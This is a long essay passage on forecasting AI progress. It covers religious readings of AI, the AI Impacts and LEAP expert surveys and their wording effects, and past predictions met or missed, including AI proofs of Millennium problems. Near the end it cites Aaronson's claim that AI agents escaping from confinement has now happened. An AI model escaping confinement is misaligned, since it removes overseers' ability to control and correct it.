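His argument draws on an older dispute between the philosophers Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg. In 1949 Löwith claimed that the modern idea of progress was merely the Christian hope of salvation in secular form, and so could not legitimately be called rational. Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had developed the idea themselves from their accumulating discoveries, after the apocalypse repeatedly failed to arrive. He thought their mistake came later, when they expected progress to answer the questions that religion had left behind, such as what history is for.

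The comparison is modestly useful for identifying which parts of an AI forecast deserve extra suspicion. The claim that a well-designed system would settle every human disagreement and bring history to a perfect close answers a religious need, while the claim that a badly designed one could do enormous damage does not. Moynihan thinks that people who believe such a perfect outcome is within reach will be tempted to act rashly to achieve it. He admits to having overreached in this way at the end of his own book.

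Some theologians see no need to separate religious expectations from technological ones. Lincoln Cannon, a leading thinker among Mormon transhumanists, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity are "the same thing" to him. He believes in both, so he doesn't take the comparison as a criticism. He said that Kurzweil, unlike him, would hold that God doesn't exist yet.

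Randall Reed, a scholar of religion, argues that people naturally describe superintelligence as all-knowing and all-powerful because it might come close to being both. If he is right, the religious language is a fairly accurate description of an unusual machine. Singler objects that the scenarios behind this claim come from an apocalyptic culture and owe a good deal to science fiction. She may well be right about their origins, but Reed's point depends on whether anyone can build such a machine.

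The theologian Noreen Herzfeld rejects the idea of a divine AI and prefers the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and can't stop it. The broom does exactly what he told it to do, without malice. "We know it works, but we don't know how," Herzfeld writes of AI. Most of the engineers who build it would accept that as a description of their own position.

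## What surveys of experts measure

Most studies of how people hold beliefs about AI have covered small or self-selected groups. Expert surveys ask thousands of AI researchers for dates and probabilities. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. The group surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presents the results of the last two surveys and was published in a journal in October 2025. By then the newest answers were two years old. Researchers gave them in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and many may have changed their minds since.

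### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at a leading AI venue. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the authors from two machine-learning conferences, and 738 people, or 17%, replied. In 2023 it covered six venues, offered each participant $50, and received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%.

The team asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about full automation of labor (FAOL), which exists once machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. In both questions, the team told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think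 about "feasibility, not adoption".

Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, which gave a probability for every year, and then averaged the curves. They report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The year in which the average forecast reaches 50% isn't necessarily one a typical researcher would name. Suppose five out of ten researchers are sure high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive by 2035, and the other five are sure it never will. The average reaches 50% in 2035, a date half of them reject. If one of the first five switches to "never", the average never rises above 40%, so there is no date to report. Real answers were less extreme, but some people did write "never", which the survey team entered in 2023 as 100 million years.

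| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers (HLMI, FAOL) | 259, 97 | 461, 202 | 1,714, 774 |

The date by which surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months to October 2023. The 2023 survey added new venues, but researchers from the two original conferences gave almost the same HLMI date as the other respondents, so the added venues don't explain the change.

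### Sixty-nine years apart

In 2023 the 50% date for FAOL was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. This is hard to explain because the two questions are close to logically equivalent. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. FAOL might come slightly before HLMI, since some tasks belong to no occupation, but it can't come long after. Yet the researchers' combined answers put it more than sixty years after HLMI in all three surveys. They also put HLMI ahead of the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers, although HLMI would include the tasks in both occupations.

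Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone who expected a world war or a ban on AI research had a reason to give a later date for FAOL. The FAOL question also came last in a series. Respondents first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last. Many chose jobs in computing, mathematics or science. Somebody who has just thought of one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date than somebody thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

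The disagreement between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts looks somewhat larger in years than it is. The average probability of FAOL reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so it rises by about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, any wording that makes people ten points less confident delays the 50% date by about twenty years. But the difference in probability is also large. The researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while a straight line between the two FAOL dates gives FAOL only about 15% by then.

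A second wording effect is easier to interpret because the team designed the survey to measure it. A randomly chosen half of the respondents said how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A person with a definite forecast could describe the same curve in either version. Yet the group given fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057, while the group given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away, in 2040. Respondents in 2016 and 2022 had also given later dates when the years were fixed. Perhaps people who see "40 years" on a form take it as a hint about what a sensible answer would be.

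How a question is asked can affect the public's answers even more than experts'. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

### What the respondents had in mind

Most respondents probably worked out their dates while filling in the survey. The whole survey took a median of about 16 minutes, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. The team discarded answers from about 200 people who gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a higher chance of AI reaching a milestone by 2033 than by 2043.

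Respondents may also have misread the questions, as even specialists do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the think tank RAND, that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question asked respondents to ignore deployment. A language model may have introduced this error, since language models wrote most of the first draft, but human researchers checked it. If some respondents also imagined hospitals and courts actually replacing their staff, a date in the next century was a reasonable answer to the question as they understood it.

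Under either explanation, the respondents could still have had beliefs about AI. A researcher can be convinced that AI is improving quickly, and will one day outperform people, without having a date in mind. Neurologists and chemists probably don't have dates for solving the big problems in their own fields either. In Levy's terms, a belief like this has little content, so a small change in the question can produce a very different number, which makes the number a poor record of anything the researcher believed before the survey.

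The instability also counts against the idea that AI researchers are repeating a shared doctrine. Members of a movement with a prophecy usually agree on its date, and would give the same date however they were asked. The researchers' individual answers ranged from a few years to never.

Some people do have settled forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his co-authors define this as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. They listed their reasons, including new test results and a higher estimate of how quickly AI was learning to do longer tasks. A more subjective reason was that a new model had impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered the standard he thought an automated coder would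 have to meet. Still, readers can see which evidence changed the date and argue with it, which they can't do with a number someone came up with during a 16-minute survey.

The surveys are more informative about changes in opinion than about dates. Wording that biases answers should bias them in the same direction every year, so a change between surveys can still reflect a change in opinion. In 2023, even the version of the HLMI question that drew longer forecasts produced a shorter expected wait than the two versions combined had in 2022. Researchers also gave earlier dates for 21 of the 32 narrower tasks included in both surveys. But the average change for those tasks was only one year, which suggests that much of the thirteen-year shift in the HLMI forecast came from vague impressions of the distant future.

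### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes a newer project that surveys many of the same people every month. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events).

The panel's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as commercially available AI that costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by how well people did them in 2025. Somewhat confusingly,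 a footnote gives another definition, in which the AI must beat the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in the first sense would be recognised before 2100. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

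The median estimates are an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it does arrive this century, an even chance that it arrives by 2050. Summarizing them as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the one-in-five chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the two medians puts the chance by 2050 at about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), though this is a rough figure because the medians may come from different people. The chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

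The institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, rather than the probability that it would exist. This gets round the lack of an accepted test, but respondents also have to forecast other people's opinions. A panellist who expects the technology in 2040, followed by twenty years of argument about whether it counts, should forecast agreement in 2060. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel is due to run for only three years, so respondents had to imagine what its members would say decades after it had closed.

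The institute has itself mixed up these two kinds of forecast. In 2025 it asked what share of panellists would describe AI progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert thought 23% would choose "rapid", and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone could be almost certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect a quarter of the panel to say that it was. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the mistake.

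Wave 8 also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

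These changes are small, but some participants changed their answers much more. In nine months, 15% raised their answer by more than a whole level and 11% lowered it by as much. About a quarter of the panel therefore changed their estimate of AI's importance by more than the difference in importance between credit cards and electricity. Some had presumably learned something, while others may have had no settled view to begin with.

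The answers on importance also seem to conflict with those on AGI. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, which would make it transformative under Karnofsky's definition. But their other answers imply only about a 20% chance that the panel would agree that AGI exists by 2039. A panellist could defend both numbers, since AI might transform society without being AGI, or before the panel agreed that it was. The phrase "technology of the millennium" may also prompt higher estimates than a definition based on percentiles. The institute's next wave, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about catastrophes and cybercrime.

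### Who expects what

Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported in November that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. This doesn't contradict LEAP, because "may" fits any probability above zero and "experts" can mean anyone from a company founder to a professor.

| Who | What they were dating | Central date | When they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of AI companies | AGI, in their own various senses | Within one to four years | Early 2026 |
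| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | AGI, on the site's stricter question | April 2030 | November 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 |
| Conference authors | HLMI | 2047 | October 2023 |
| Conference authors | FAOL | 2116 | October 2023 |

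Almost every row of the table has a different target, so the table doesn't rank groups from optimists to pessimists. Metaculus forecasters and superforecasters have similar skills, but their dates are 17 years apart. A large part of the difference is probably that the Metaculus question requires a system to pass a fixed list of tests, while the superforecasters' question requires a majority of experts to agree about every desk job in the economy.

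Economists often seem more cautious than computer scientists because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists forecast when it will change the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Differences in definition don't explain all of the disagreement among experts. Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisation who look at the same data can still reach very different conclusions. In 2025, LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. The question had no vague terms to interpret, yet a quarter of the experts gave a chance of at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

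The views of ordinary staff at AI companies are harder to establish than those of their leaders. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the American government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It says that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", but it doesn't show how many colleagues declined to sign, or when the signatories themselves expect such automation. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who disagreed about both the timing and the danger. The interviewers chose people for the variety of their views, so the sample can show that insiders disagree but not which view is more common.

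Two other surveys had no questions about dates. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, found that 76% of 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This figure, which sceptics often cite, measures opinion about a method. Someone who thinks AGI needs one more invention, and expects it next year, would be among the 76%. "Scaling up" is also ambiguous. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four things that companies have been scaling, including the time a model spends on each answer and the software that lets it work as an agent. Respondents who thought only of training larger models were answering a narrower question than those who had all four in mind.

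The other survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), comes from University College London and covers 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey left AGI undefined and gave no deadline, so someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2400 could give the same answer. The answers may still reflect a general outlook. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and 2% of them named hype as their main worry, compared with 10% of those who rejected inevitability.

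### Who answers, and who objects

The 2023 AI Impacts survey became famous for its median respondent's estimate of a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Journalists reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints from researchers who had been invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, objecting that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without saying how it would happen.

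Critics mainly worry that a survey can make guesses seem authoritative. The average of 2,778 people's answers looks like a scientific finding even if none of them has special knowledge of the future. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly complain that AI Impacts treated its respondents as having privileged access to the answer. Some critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations that campaign about existential risk.

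Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that the subject deserves "at least one survey". She also said that she had written one of the best summaries of the arguments against expecting AI to kill everyone. Her journal article is more cautious than the headlines were. It warns against treating experts' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth, and describes the effects of question wording as evidence against the predictions' accuracy.

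Dietterich objected to the instruction to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. But the team also asked respondents one of three questions about extinction without that instruction, and the medians were 5% or 10%, so the assumption didn't produce the alarming figure. This doesn't answer his broader objection that few respondents were doing a careful risk analysis and nobody asked them to explain their reasoning.

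The results could also be biased if people with unusual opinions were more likely to reply. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers, and she guessed that the survey would attract more junior people. Grace and colleagues confirmed this when they compared samples of people who had and hadn't replied. Those with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invited researcher. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with that many citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents.

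People working in industry were also under-represented, with their share among respondents only 61% of their share among non-respondents. This could affect the forecast dates more, if people closest to the newest models expect faster progress. However, the team found no significant link between most such characteristics and people's answers about HLMI.

Bias from opinions about AI itself is harder to assess, because nobody knows what the 85% who didn't reply think. The team tried to limit it by paying participants and by describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress", but the invitation linked to the earlier surveys, so researchers could find out what kind of questions to expect. People who had thought a lot about the question gave a median risk of extinction of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. If worried researchers were keener to reply, or critics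 like Dietterich stayed away, the published figure would be too high. Only about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of such machines, which suggests that committed campaigners didn't dominate the sample.

The London survey had a 7.6% response rate and did not pay respondents, so it is at least as exposed to this problem. It asked researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI, and just 3% named existential risk. This result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, although O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a correction to the attention that extinction gets. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, too, more respondents (86%) considered false information a substantial or extreme concern than any other scenario.

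AI researchers may have become more worried since 2023. That year, 35% of AI Impacts respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Some of that increase may be a real change of mind, but the new survey also offered a different choice to a different group of people.

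## What happened to earlier predictions

Surveys record what experts expect from AI, but judging how well experts predict it requires forecasts whose dates have passed. The oldest forecasts predicted advances much too early, while many recent ones predicted them too late.

### Always twenty years away

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He set a clear date and standard, and he was plainly wrong. He and his colleague Allen Newell had made narrower predictions in 1957, including that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, but in 1997, thirty years later than predicted.

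In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 put it about 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions whose dates had not yet arrived looked much like those that had already failed.

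Armstrong and Sotala's data suggest that many people say "about twenty years" whatever the state of the technology, but a person can keep postponing the date in good faith. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of its arriving within twenty years is then 50%, and if it hasn't arrived after ten years, the median date will again be twenty years away. The person is consistent, but a long wait should make them doubt the 3.4%, because at that rate there is only a one-in-eight chance of sixty years passing without AI. Armstrong and Sotala compared different people, so their data can't show how often any one person postponed a date.

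Armstrong and Sotala also tested a more cynical explanation, the "Maes–Garreau law", and found no support for it. Under this law, which the writer Kevin Kelly named, people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just early enough for them to enjoy it. If that were generally true, predicted dates would cluster shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such cluster, although Ray Kurzweil seems to fit the law, since he was born in 1948, expects the singularity in the mid-2040s and hopes to live to see it.

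Their collection contains only predictions that people chose to publish, and someone who expects human-level AI in two hundred years has little reason to write an article about it. This would make the record look worse than expert opinion was.

### When AI arrived early

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked them about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. On the AI questions, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened.

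| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

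These four outcomes weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models would have got all four wrong for the same reason. The superforecasters' errors in the table are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for all four outcomes, but that calculation assumes independence.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. The experts made better guesses about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

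The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk, so the accuracy scores don't show whose risk estimates deserve more weight.

Newer forecasts have also been too slow. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, LEAP's median expert in 2025 expected the best AI to score 75% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2030. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier in September 2026. Late in 2025, the panel's median expert also expected a score of 33% on a set of fifteen difficult programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This miss is less dramatic than it sounds, because 33% meant five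 problems, and earlier models had already solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

The panel has also forecast the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had come close to the experts' year-end forecast in under three weeks.

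The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the same experts gave 2030 as their median date for AI to manage eight-hour tasks, while superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. In 2025, METR had estimated that the length of task AI could manage doubled about every seven months. At that rate, going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than ten months, so most experts' forecasts implied a sharp slowdown.

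### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Between August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts.

A year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI solution to the first of them. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that helps describe how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians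 ran it through several checkers and confirmed it the next day.

LEAP grades such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 10% scores 0.81 and one who said 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting the probability they believe, so exaggerating doesn't help.

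The experts' 10% forecast for 2027 will probably earn an excellent score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. The institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in a suitable publication and requires that mathematicians generally accept it. No solution had appeared by the end of 2025, so the answer for 2027 has to be no. Mayland, who had read the rules, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

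Even 2030 is uncertain. Alpöge released computer code but no conventional paper, so the two years may not have started. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but defends the institute's "unhurried" evaluation. The institute took more than seven years to award the only prize it has given. Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted a rival 900-page proof without using AI. An AI's contribution counts as substantial help only if people probably couldn't have produced it without the AI, and that would be harder to argue if Masullo's proof is correct.

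So a forecaster could be badly wrong about AI and still score well. The median answer suggests that many experts weren't thinking about the rules, since anyone who was should have given 2027 a probability close to zero. They were probably forecasting AI's mathematical performance. If so, they gave a 10% chance to something that happened twice, more than a year before the deadline.

Their written reasons are easier to judge than their numbers. Some of those with low forecasts did mention the two-year wait. Others thought AI would need "entirely new architectures", or that the current generation couldn't do this kind of creative mathematics. One cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. These claims about what AI could do now look wrong.

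Experts with high forecasts often relied on Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and its partners were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Hassabis's prediction was about two months too early and had the wrong company, but it was much closer than those of the experts who dismissed him. Mayland said his forecast depended more on whether to take Hassabis seriously than on anything else. People who treat every statement from a company head as a sales pitch will sometimes ignore good information.

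People were still surprised after the first solution. Williams reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. OpenAI had its model try all six open problems at the start of September, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026)).

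The proofs show that very capable forecasters, including some with no stake in AI companies, underestimated AI. But none of this shows that AGI is near. Williams points out that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

### Forecasters who changed their dates

A belief that tracks evidence should sometimes move in the unwelcome direction. If a forecaster knows that next year's news will push their predicted date back, they should already predict a later date. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 40% chance by 2030 and expect to go up to 55% after a good year. If good and bad years are equally likely, the forecaster should expect to fall to 25% after a bad one.

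Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027* have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. They moved them later in December 2025, mainly because of a new model in which they assumed that partly automated research would speed up AI progress less than they had thought. Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier again in April 2026, and the group did the same in November. The forecasts concern different milestones, so they can't be read as one series, but a group reciting a fixed date would be unlikely to have published the delay. The April revision rested partly on Kokotajlo's impression of a new AI system, which outsiders can't check, but he changed his forecast without changing his definition of an automated coder, the milestone he was forecasting.

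The group also encourages people to record forecasts before the year begins. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its 2025 survey takers were collectively about right on test scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. People swept up in enthusiasm would probably have overestimated revenue growth too.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in less than a year. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites AI's progress in subjects where a computer can check the answer, and METR's assessment, after three months inside Anthropic, of how much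 AI has sped up work there.

He still holds the argument he had made for a year and a half, that AI models are less useful at work because they learn so poorly on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, he thinks it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. But he now expects AI to automate AI research first, and the improved systems to do the rest. His new date therefore depends on the intelligence explosion, and proofs in mathematics support that date only to the extent that AI research resembles mathematics.

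Ege Erdil looks at the same progress and expects a longer wait. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that he and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, differ mainly over what test scores mean. Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, treated them as a fairly good guide to progress towards human-level AI, but Erdil didn't. Erdil could therefore watch AI exceed every forecast in the table above without changing his date much. His view can still be tested, because he has made some predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and robots that can do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

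In a November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. He had earlier argued for "multi-decade" timelines, and 2040 is only fourteen years away, so his forecast has probably moved earlier too.

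The explosion is at least 2.5 times as likely to happen before 2029 on Kokotajlo's figures as on Erdil's, while no explosion by then is at least 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's figures as on Kokotajlo's. Either result would be a reason to trust one of them somewhat more, but it wouldn't show that the other had been unreasonable.

### What happens when prophecy fails

Critics often predict that believers in AGI will respond to a missed date by believing more strongly. The idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. The group expected a flying saucer to rescue believers before the flood.

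Festinger and his colleagues set out five conditions under which a failed prediction should make people try harder to win converts. The believers must be deeply convinced, and they must have done things for the belief that are hard to undo, such as leaving a job. The belief must be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believers must recognise that events have refuted it. They must also have one another's support. A person in this position thinks both "I gave up everything for this" and "it was false", and the two thoughts clash. Giving up the belief is painful, and every new convert makes it seem more likely to be true after all.

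The book reports that no saucer came, and that before dawn Martin received a message saying the little group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. It says that people who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers, and that followers who spent that night apart from the group were more likely to lose their faith. Festinger and his colleagues took this difference as evidence for their last condition.

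Thomas Kelly disputes most of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly opened papers from Festinger's archive. He argues that the group had been seeking converts well before the date and that its members soon gave up the belief. The researchers had also influenced the events they reported. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later said that he had brought about the climax of the story, and observers invented psychic experiences. If Kelly is right, the book can't show how believers behave without outside influence.

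Research on other groups had already weakened the theory. Lorne Dawson's 1999 review, *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, found that many groups survive a failed date, but few respond by recruiting harder. They are more likely to reinterpret the prophecy. When Christ did not return in 1844, some of William Miller's followers concluded that the date was right but marked the start of a new task for Christ in heaven. They went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

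It is no longer safe to say that a failed prediction makes believers more fervent. Festinger's third condition is still useful, whatever happened in Chicago, because a claim has to be specific before anyone can show that it failed. The Adventists kept their claim by saying the event had happened where nobody could observe it. Some people do this and others leave the movement, so one has to check what a particular forecaster did.

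### Updating or redefining

Three questions help to tell an honest revision from a rescue.

1. Did the forecaster write down the criterion before the result?
2. Did they admit the miss?
3. Did their probabilities change afterwards, including those for later dates?

The last is the hardest to fake, because a person can admit a mistake and then keep making the same predictions.

Sceptics should have to answer these questions too. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and other computer scientists named the signs that would make them take an AI takeover seriously, including AI agents escaping from confinement and AI solving Millennium problems. Both have now happened, and he complains that people respond to each success by saying that no one ever doubted it and naming a new sign. His complaint is fair against anyone who did this, but he is working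 from memory and doesn't identify them. The reasons LEAP's experts wrote down in 2025 are better evidence. An expert who thought then that AI was incapable of such proofs, and whose date for AGI hasn't changed, should be able to explain why the proofs made no difference.

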